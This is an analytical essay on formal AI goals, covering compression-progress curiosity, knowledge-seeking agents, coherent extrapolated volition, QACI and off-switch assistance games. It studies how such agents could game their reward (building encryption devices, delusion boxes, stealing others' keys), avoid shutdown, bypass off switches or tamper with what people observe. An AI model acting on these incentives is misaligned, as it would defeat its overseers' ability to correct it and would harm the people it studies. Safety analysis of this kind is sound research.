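Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key, and the program for the cipher takes 10,000 bits. Until the agent learns the key, it has to store the encrypted stream in full, which takes a million bits. Afterwards it can store the cipher program, the key and an instruction to print a million zeros, which take about 10,300 bits. The agent therefore earns about 990,000 bits by learning the key. The next time, it already has the cipher program, so it earns about 999,700 bits by learning a new key for another million zeros.

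This is close to the most any activity could earn, because the agent's total reward cannot exceed the number of bits it has received, as long as the compressor can store new data unchanged. Even the greatest scientific discoveries could earn only about 0.03% more reward than the device on the same amount of data. The device is also much more reliable than science, since the agent can be sure that an answer exists and that it will arrive on schedule.

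Arbital uses the case as an example of an unforeseen maximum. Banning encryption would probably not help. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of pi look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can compute them. A device could instead print the digits of an obscure constant and later reveal which one it was.

### Does the failure depend on limited computing power?

Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, according to Looks. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short secret number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If an n-bit seed produces 2ⁿ bits, a 30-bit seed produces about a billion. An agent that stores the sequence and then looks up the seed makes enormous compression progress, but hardly anyone would find this interesting.

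Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent measures a description and which programs it can find. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that built the device knows that the device encrypts zeros. The agent could therefore write a short program that stores the first 300 bits of the stream and tries all 2²⁵⁶ keys until one turns those bits into zeros, but no computer could finish running it.

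Schmidhuber offers two ways to measure a description. One counts only its length. The other adds the logarithm of its running time, so that halving the time is worth one bit. If testing each key takes about 300 steps, the search adds about 264 bits. Ignoring a few dozen bits for the rest of the program, the results are roughly as follows:

| What counts as a description | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
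|---|---|---|---|
| Only programs the agent can run | 1,000,000 | 10,300 | 990,000 |
| Any program, by length and running time | 10,560 | 10,280 | 280 |
| Any program, by length alone | 10,300 | 10,260 | 40 |

The last 40 bits remain only because the search program stores a piece of the stream slightly longer than the key. An ideal compressor would avoid this.

But unlimited computing power doesn't fix the problem. An agent that always had the shortest description of its history would never improve it, so it would get no reward from physics or music either. Compression progress can motivate only agents with limited compressors, and those agents can't search through all the keys. Looks notes that Schmidhuber intended it for such agents.

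We can still apply Leake's test by imagining an unlimited calculator that chooses actions for an agent whose compressor stays limited. The calculator would choose something like the encryption device.

### Can we repair it?

The real fault might seem to be in how the agent models itself. If it recognised that it was part of the world, it would see that it had created the secret it was about to discover. The world did not become any simpler, because the device added 256 random bits to it.

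This fairly describes why the device is pointless, but an agent could understand it perfectly and still build one, because its reward depends on how many bits it saves, not on where the secret came from. Changing this would require a different goal, such as one that rewards progress only on data the agent did not produce. But that would also exclude most experiments, including those in which physicists produce collisions in a particle accelerator, and Schmidhuber wanted agents to choose their data actively, as scientists do.

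A better rule might reward only regularities that existed before the agent acted, but many of those are other people's secrets. The agent could record encrypted messages on the internet and then steal the keys, since ordinary text is easy to compress once decrypted.

Looks suggests weighting the data by its importance. An agent would earn no reward for compressing a pseudorandom sequence, but some for compressing knowledge from books or images of human faces. Looks admits this is less elegant, though perhaps more practical. Weighting seems a sensible way to guide a limited agent's exploration, but most of the difficulty now lies in choosing the weights. A powerful agent could also have a device encrypt endless computer-generated faces, which would count as faces once the agent had the key.

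Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply to the related complaint that their measure ignores content. They say that taking content into account amounts to choosing a prior, a set of expectations about what kind of data will turn up. For example, an agent can expect steady progress from data it recognises as a mathematical proof and very little from data it recognises as noise. These expectations help the agent predict where progress will occur, but unlike the weights Looks proposes, they don't make some kinds of progress worth more than others.

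Without such knowledge, the agent has to rely on its record of progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber rank possible models of the data by complexity and ask how far the agent has searched beyond the last model that produced an improvement. Under two of the three general priors they study, each extra bit of complexity without an improvement roughly halves the chance of finding another, so the chance after 10 bits is about 128 times smaller than after 3. Whatever produced progress most recently is therefore the most promising thing to study, all else being equal.

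This rule is reasonable for data that nobody designed to exploit it. The theorems assume that the data comes from one of the priors, but an agent could build a device that reveals a new key every minute, so that progress never seems to run out.

Another approach is to ask a language model what people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what teaches a person something may not teach a machine anything, and that a machine should be able to explore fields that human intuition has not reached. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn as fast as possible, but for safety, a connection to human interests is an advantage. A goal without that connection would need to give the AI some other reason to care about people.

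### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent has a related goal, which is to rule out theories about its environment. Laurent Orseau's first version, from 2011, worked for deterministic environments, where each observation follows from the true theory. In a random environment it would seek out noise, because it valued observations it had considered unlikely.

Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter corrected this in 2013 by rewarding the change in the agent's beliefs:

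information gain = Σ P(θ | new data) × log₂ [P(θ | new data) / P(θ)]

θ ranges over every computable theory of the environment, P(θ) is the agent's confidence in θ before it sees the new data, and P(θ | new data) is its confidence afterwards. If the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, it gains 1 bit by trying the handle. It gains nothing from watching a light that behaves like a fair coin toss under every theory, however long it watches.

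This agent has no incentive to use the encryption device either. Once it knows that the device picks keys at random, learning a particular key teaches it no more about how the world works than seeing another coin toss. So, unlike compression progress, information gain avoids the problems of both noise and the encrypted stream.

The agent needs a probability for every computable theory, which no real machine can calculate. A practical version would have to use a limited set of theories and approximate their probabilities, and might have weaknesses of its own.

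The improvement also does little to protect people, since the agent would still have reason to take a city apart. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent avoids traps it could not escape. That is useful for a robot exploring near a cliff, but the agent would also have reason to avoid being switched off, since that would end its learning.

### Maximally curious AI

Elon Musk made a less formal proposal in an April 2023 interview. He described a "truth-seeking" AI that would try to understand the universe, and suggested that it would be unlikely to destroy humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched the company xAI that July, he called a maximally curious AI the safest kind to build. He also worried that an AI given an explicit moral code might come to follow the opposite of that code.

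The writer Scott Alexander replied the same month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI any chosen goal, so choosing curiosity doesn't avoid the main problem. He also doubted that curiosity about people would protect them, since scientists are curious about fruit flies and their research usually harms the flies.

Musk did not give a formula, so the encrypted stream doesn't refute his proposal directly. To argue that a truly curious AI would find such a device as dull as we do, someone would have to rely on a human sense of what is interesting. Nobody has yet written down that sense or shown how to train it into a machine much more capable than we are.

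Truth-seeking is a different goal from curiosity, though Musk often mentions them together. An AI might report the truth without wanting to discover more of it, and people would have good reason to want such an AI. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could know everything about human suffering and not try to reduce it.

xAI's August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* still presented AI as a way to understand the universe, but it relied on more ordinary safety measures, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and testing how often they lie under pressure. It set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on that test. This is a very weak requirement for a truth-seeking system, but outsiders can at least check it.

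### What would a curious AI owe the people it studies?

Schmidhuber's formula contains no term for what happens to the people who supply the data, so their consent and welfare matter only if they affect how much the agent learns.

History gives little reason to think that interest in people is enough to protect them. From 1932 to 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment, even after penicillin became widely available. Researchers today have to get informed consent, limit harm and let people withdraw. These duties restrict curiosity, and we can't derive them from it.

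A defender of Musk's argument can reply, with some force, that an AI would at least keep people alive, since dead people produce no new data. But an agent could also learn a lot by putting people in unusual or frightening situations, and it might not need many people. In Schmidhuber's account of faces, an observer who has learned a typical face needs to store only how each new face differs from it. The agent would save fewer bits on the billionth person than on the first few.

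People also have to compete with other sources of reward. Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime lasts about 3 billion seconds, and that the brain could store sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. A record of everything one person sees and hears would therefore contain about 300 trillion bits. Even if the agent could save every one of those bits through compression, it could get the same reward in three and a half days from a device that encrypted a billion zeros per second.

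An agent that learned about people only within rules those people had agreed to would be much safer. But the rules would have to come from outside the goal of compression progress, and the agent would need a reason to follow them when breaking them would teach it more.

### Verdicts on compression progress

- **Robustness to optimisation:** poor. A weak agent may explore usefully, but a powerful one can earn almost the maximum reward by encrypting regular data and revealing the keys. Information gain avoids this particular failure, though not the incentive to take things apart.
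- **Fit with considered judgements:** poor. Many people value science and art for their own sake, but the goal ranks a supply of artificial secrets above both and gives no weight to the people it studies.
- **Corrigibility:** poor. Schmidhuber's formula adds up rewards until the agent's death and, as he notes, takes into account that the agent may be able to live longer. An agent that expects to keep learning therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown.
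- **Stable reference:** poor. The agent can always identify its own history, but that history consists of inputs it can arrange for itself. A delusion box that encrypted its output with a hidden key would serve as well as a device in the outside world.
- **Trainability:** mixed. Engineers have used approximations for decades as an extra reward for exploration, and these can help agents collect external reward faster. The exact measure requires repeated tests on the whole history, and it is hard to work out which experience led to an improvement.

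## Do goals that refer to human judgement meet the criteria better?

The rules that would make a curious AI safe have to come from people, and a designer can try to write people into the goal itself. Such a goal doesn't state what is good, but names a process by which people would decide. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic form:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

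Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum Wiki's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI's values directly. The formula refers to a person, so it avoids the objection that human value is too complex for a short goal. It becomes a formal goal only when someone defines "I", "would judge" and "idealised" mathematically.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave the best-known informal version. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

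An AI with this goal would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred became that person, his earlier wish would horrify him, so the AI would leave it out of its account of what people would want.

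The AI then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

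These are sensible precautions, but Yudkowsky gave no formula for any of them. He thought writing the extrapolation as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, because in the essay he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

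### A person with a very long time to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaced the informal description with a definition. It first identifies a person mathematically, using the simplest programs that reproduce detailed data about a brain. It then places this model of the person in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they want. The goal is whatever utility function the modelled person eventually decides on.

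Nobody has to run this process. The definition is precise because it amounts to a program that would return the utility of any outcome if run for long enough. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The imagined person lives in conditions no human has experienced and might reach strange conclusions. They could take precautions, such as having copies of themselves check one another's reasoning, but the designers can't be sure these would work. An AI could also be capable enough to take power from people but unable to work out what the imagined person would decide.

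Christiano later suggested a version that relies on people living in the real world under an AI's protection. They would say how they want their own future to go, or leave the decision to their later selves. These people should be easier for an AI to predict, since it has to predict human behaviour anyway to plan well. But someone who realised that the AI had made a mistake in their past might not report it, because the AI would then choose a different history in which they might not exist.

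### How QACI works

QACI, Orthogonal's preferred goal, stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It identifies a person through a computer file instead of a brain. Someone receives a question in a file, spends a fixed time on it, perhaps a day, and saves an answer. The goal depends on what they would have saved if the file had contained a different question.

Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in 2023. In outline, the definition works as follows:

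1. Consider every possible universe, giving more weight to those with simpler laws and starting conditions.
2. Find the original question file in each universe. Two other large files help to pick out the right place. They might contain the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.
3. Replace the question file with a new question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
4. Look in the future of this altered world for the person's answer, which carries a digital signature.
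5. Read the answer as mathematics that gives a score to each action the AI could take.
6. Combine the scores from all the possible universes and locations. The AI then picks the action that it expects to score highest.

The second step is difficult because this definition treats a universe as the state of a vast computation, in which nothing is labelled as a file. QACI therefore uses pairs of programs. One program splits the state into the file and everything else, and the other puts a new file in the same place. A pair gets more weight if its programs are short and fast, and if the altered universe shares more of its past with the original.

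The file must be long enough for this to work. Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to describe where a certain laptop stores the file, and the file contains 8,000 random bits. A program that contained a copy of the file instead would need at least 8,000 bits. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, the program that finds the real file on the laptop gets about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as the one that contains a copy.

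The person doesn't have to solve ethics in a day. Their answer is a piece of mathematics that can refer to the answers to further questions, so they can pass their notes to another version of themselves at the start of the same day. A chain of 10,000 days would give them about 27 years to think.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Leake and Persson define precisely what counts as replacing a question and finding its answer, but the definition is incomplete until someone supplies several missing parts. They sketch the physics using a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm. They also assume a function for signing answers that people can compute but the AI can't, even if it is superintelligent. They suggest using a quantum computer to sign answers and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. It is hard to be confident that a superintelligence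 would never find a way around this.

How to combine the scores is also undecided. One option is a simple average, and another is a bargaining rule that gives scoring functions less opportunity to threaten one another. Suppose the AI thinks the file could be on the real laptop or on a copy planted by someone who wants to control the AI.

| | Weight | Score for action A | Score for action B |
|---|---|---|---|
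| Real laptop | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Planted copy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The AI chooses A, as the real person would want. If the planted copy had a weight above about 0.38, the AI would choose B. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the matching file that is closest in time. That should help against later copies in the same universe, but a copy in a different, simpler universe might still get a large weight.

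### Objections to QACI

An obvious objection is that nobody could compute any of this. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post, argues that the AI only needs to work out what the definition leads to, without running it. We can sometimes know a result this way. For example, a short proof shows that the first billion odd numbers add up to a billion squared, so nobody has to add them. But there may be no similar way to check an AI's guess about what someone would conclude after decades of thought.

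One of the harder questions raised in the discussion below the post is whose answers the AI should follow. A commenter asks how QACI would avoid choosing someone like Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. The post's author is 60% confident that both men, and nearly everyone else, would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the author says, the only sure way to get a good result is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates.

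A 60% chance is too low for a choice that might be irreversible. The commenter would not trust even his own extrapolated values, because a person with control of the universe may want different things than they would in an ordinary society. He would rather have the AI refer to a social process that most people could reasonably trust. This seems wiser than choosing one person, but someone would first have to design the process and then identify it in a physical description of the world.

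The AI may also be unsure which moral theory is right. The author considers deciding what to do in that case an ordinary part of maximising expected utility. The commenter objects that some moral theories are incompatible with expected utility, and that nobody has settled how to weigh the others against one another. QACI can leave this problem to the person answering the question, but the AI still has to act on its guess about their answer.

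An AI could also make a disastrous mistake before it is capable enough to guess well. Leake and Persson made this somewhat less likely by changing QACI to score actions instead of worlds, since a weaker AI might then choose a modest action such as printing advice. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the AI will recognise when its guesses are poor.

### Assistance games

An assistance game also makes an AI serve a person's values, but the AI can learn about those values from what the person does. The person and the AI receive the same payoff, and only the person knows what it depends on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

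Suppose the floor-cleaning robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner cares more about quiet than about clean floors. The owner shuts the door when the robot starts vacuuming. If people who prefer quiet do this 80% of the time and people who prefer clean floors do it 20% of the time, the robot should raise that probability to 80%. An ordinary reward maximiser would treat the closed door only as an obstacle.

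*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it does not know how good the action is.

In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree 60% of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average. Otherwise she will refuse, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

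| Possible value of the booking to Alice | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When Rob would otherwise book, the gain from asking equals the chance that the booking is bad for Alice multiplied by the average harm when it is bad. In the first row this is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, Rob has a positive reason to keep the off switch working.

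The theorem assumes that asking has no downside. If asking took up 1 unit of Alice's time, Rob would still ask in the first case but not in the second. The person also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics.

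### Does deference end when the agent has learned enough?

The table also shows the main weakness, which is that the gain from asking shrinks towards zero as Rob learns more about Alice and the range of possible values narrows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the person's preferences will defer only if the person never makes mistakes.

Such a robot can do without correction only if its beliefs about what Alice wants are right. Suppose Rob's designers assumed that people choose hotels only for price and comfort. After many bookings, Rob is sure that this hotel is worth between 30 and 50 to Alice. It is actually worth −20, because she is trying to avoid someone who works there. When she reaches for the off switch, Rob can explain this only as a mistake, so it has a reason to stop her in just the sort of case where people would most need the switch.

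Designers could try to keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. Nayebi proposes basing corrigibility on ranked rewards, which doesn't depend on the agent remaining uncertain about what people want.

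### When the agent knows something the person does not

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether it has received code for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

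| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, users with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to them on average. Users with version 2.0 should agree, so the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The AI does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, although the AI and the user want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

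Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But when the person knows only some of what the AI knows, giving them more information can make the AI defer less, and so can limited communication. If the AI could tell the person everything it had seen, the person could safely make every decision. An AI can easily share one fact about a piece of code, but a much more capable AI might know far more than it could explain.

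The AI that deletes files is serving its user well, and the user might agree to this policy in advance. The danger is that an AI that is wrong about its user's payoffs would bypass the switch for the same reason. Garber and colleagues also report earlier work in which an AI in an assistance game had an incentive to tamper with what people could observe.

### Misleading signals

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer even without private information. One reason is that it might not value learning. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can rationally refuse free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so most real agents would have reason to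 doubt their updating.

The other reason is that people sometimes say yes when they mean no, or deceive themselves about what they want. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and that her answer is wrong with probability ε. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring if ε is above about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

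Defenders have replied that an AI that doubts it has understood someone correctly should not always defer. Neth agrees that not deferring can be rational, but only if the AI started with reasonable beliefs about what people want. Assistance games were attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward, but writing down the right starting beliefs may be just as hard.

Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that even one may do lasting harm if the action is irreversible, and gives Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI that was confident in the plan might go ahead without asking. Neth also sees no good reason to think such failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals.

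Neth is right that the off-switch game gives no guarantee, but uncertainty still helps when there is a lot of it. With the original range of −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob keeps asking as long as Alice's answers are wrong less than about 31% of the time. The approach is therefore most reliable early on, while the AI knows little about the people it serves. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the model to several AI agents and finds that designers can make them defer in particular cases by choosing suitable beliefs for them.

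### What the reference to people costs

These goals fit considered judgements better than a simple quantity does, because those judgements are part of the definition. A universe full of encryption devices would rank highest under QACI only if the person, after as much thought as they wanted, asked for one. But designers can't calculate what the goal ranks highest, so when they apply Leake's test of the unlimited calculator to QACI, they have to trust the process without checking its result.

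These goals also do worse on computability. QACI's definition uses programs that always finish, and no general method can recognise these even in the limit. Assistance games with a finite number of possibilities are computable but can still be extremely hard to solve. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), finding the best way to help someone with an unknown goal is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for solving them can take impractically long.

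Good approximations are sometimes possible. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft when the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. It was the first method to solve assistance games at a large scale, and the results suggest that they may have advantages over ordinary training on human feedback. But the programmers had fully described the Minecraft world, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can find the right person, or the things they care about, in a model it has learned for itself.

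QACI's supporters think it makes this problem easier, because a long enough string of bits is nearly unique and stays the same whatever the true physics is. This is an advantage over a goal about diamonds, which can lose its meaning in an ontological crisis. But the AI has to use the string to identify the right person in the right universe, and an error could give someone else control of the AI. An assistance game usually starts with a known person, but the payoff still depends on states in the AI's model, which may change.

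### Verdicts on QACI and assistance games

- **Robustness to optimisation:** mixed for both. More capable agents should do better by QACI's standard if it finds the right person and that person answers well, but a hostile copy or a flawed answer could be catastrophic. In an assistance game, a powerful agent with mistaken starting beliefs pursues a proxy, and it may gain by interfering with what people see.
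- **Fit with considered judgements:** good in principle for QACI, mixed for assistance games. QACI gives a person time to reflect, though others might not share their conclusions. Assistance games rely on what people's behaviour reveals, and usually represent it with a single payoff, which may leave out conflicting or incommensurable values.
- **Corrigibility:** poor for QACI, mixed for assistance games. QACI gives an AI no reason to accept correction unless the person's answer includes one. An AI in an assistance game has a reason to defer while it is uncertain, but the reason weakens as it learns and may disappear if it distrusts people's answers.
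- **Stable reference:** mixed for both. QACI's file does not depend on any one theory of physics, but the AI has to find the right copy. An assistance game needs a model of the person and their payoff that survives changes in the AI's picture of the world.
- **Trainability:** poor for QACI, mixed for assistance games. QACI needs an AI that takes a mathematical goal as input and makes good guesses about it, and nobody has shown how to train one. AssistanceZero shows that assistance games can work in a large simulated environment.
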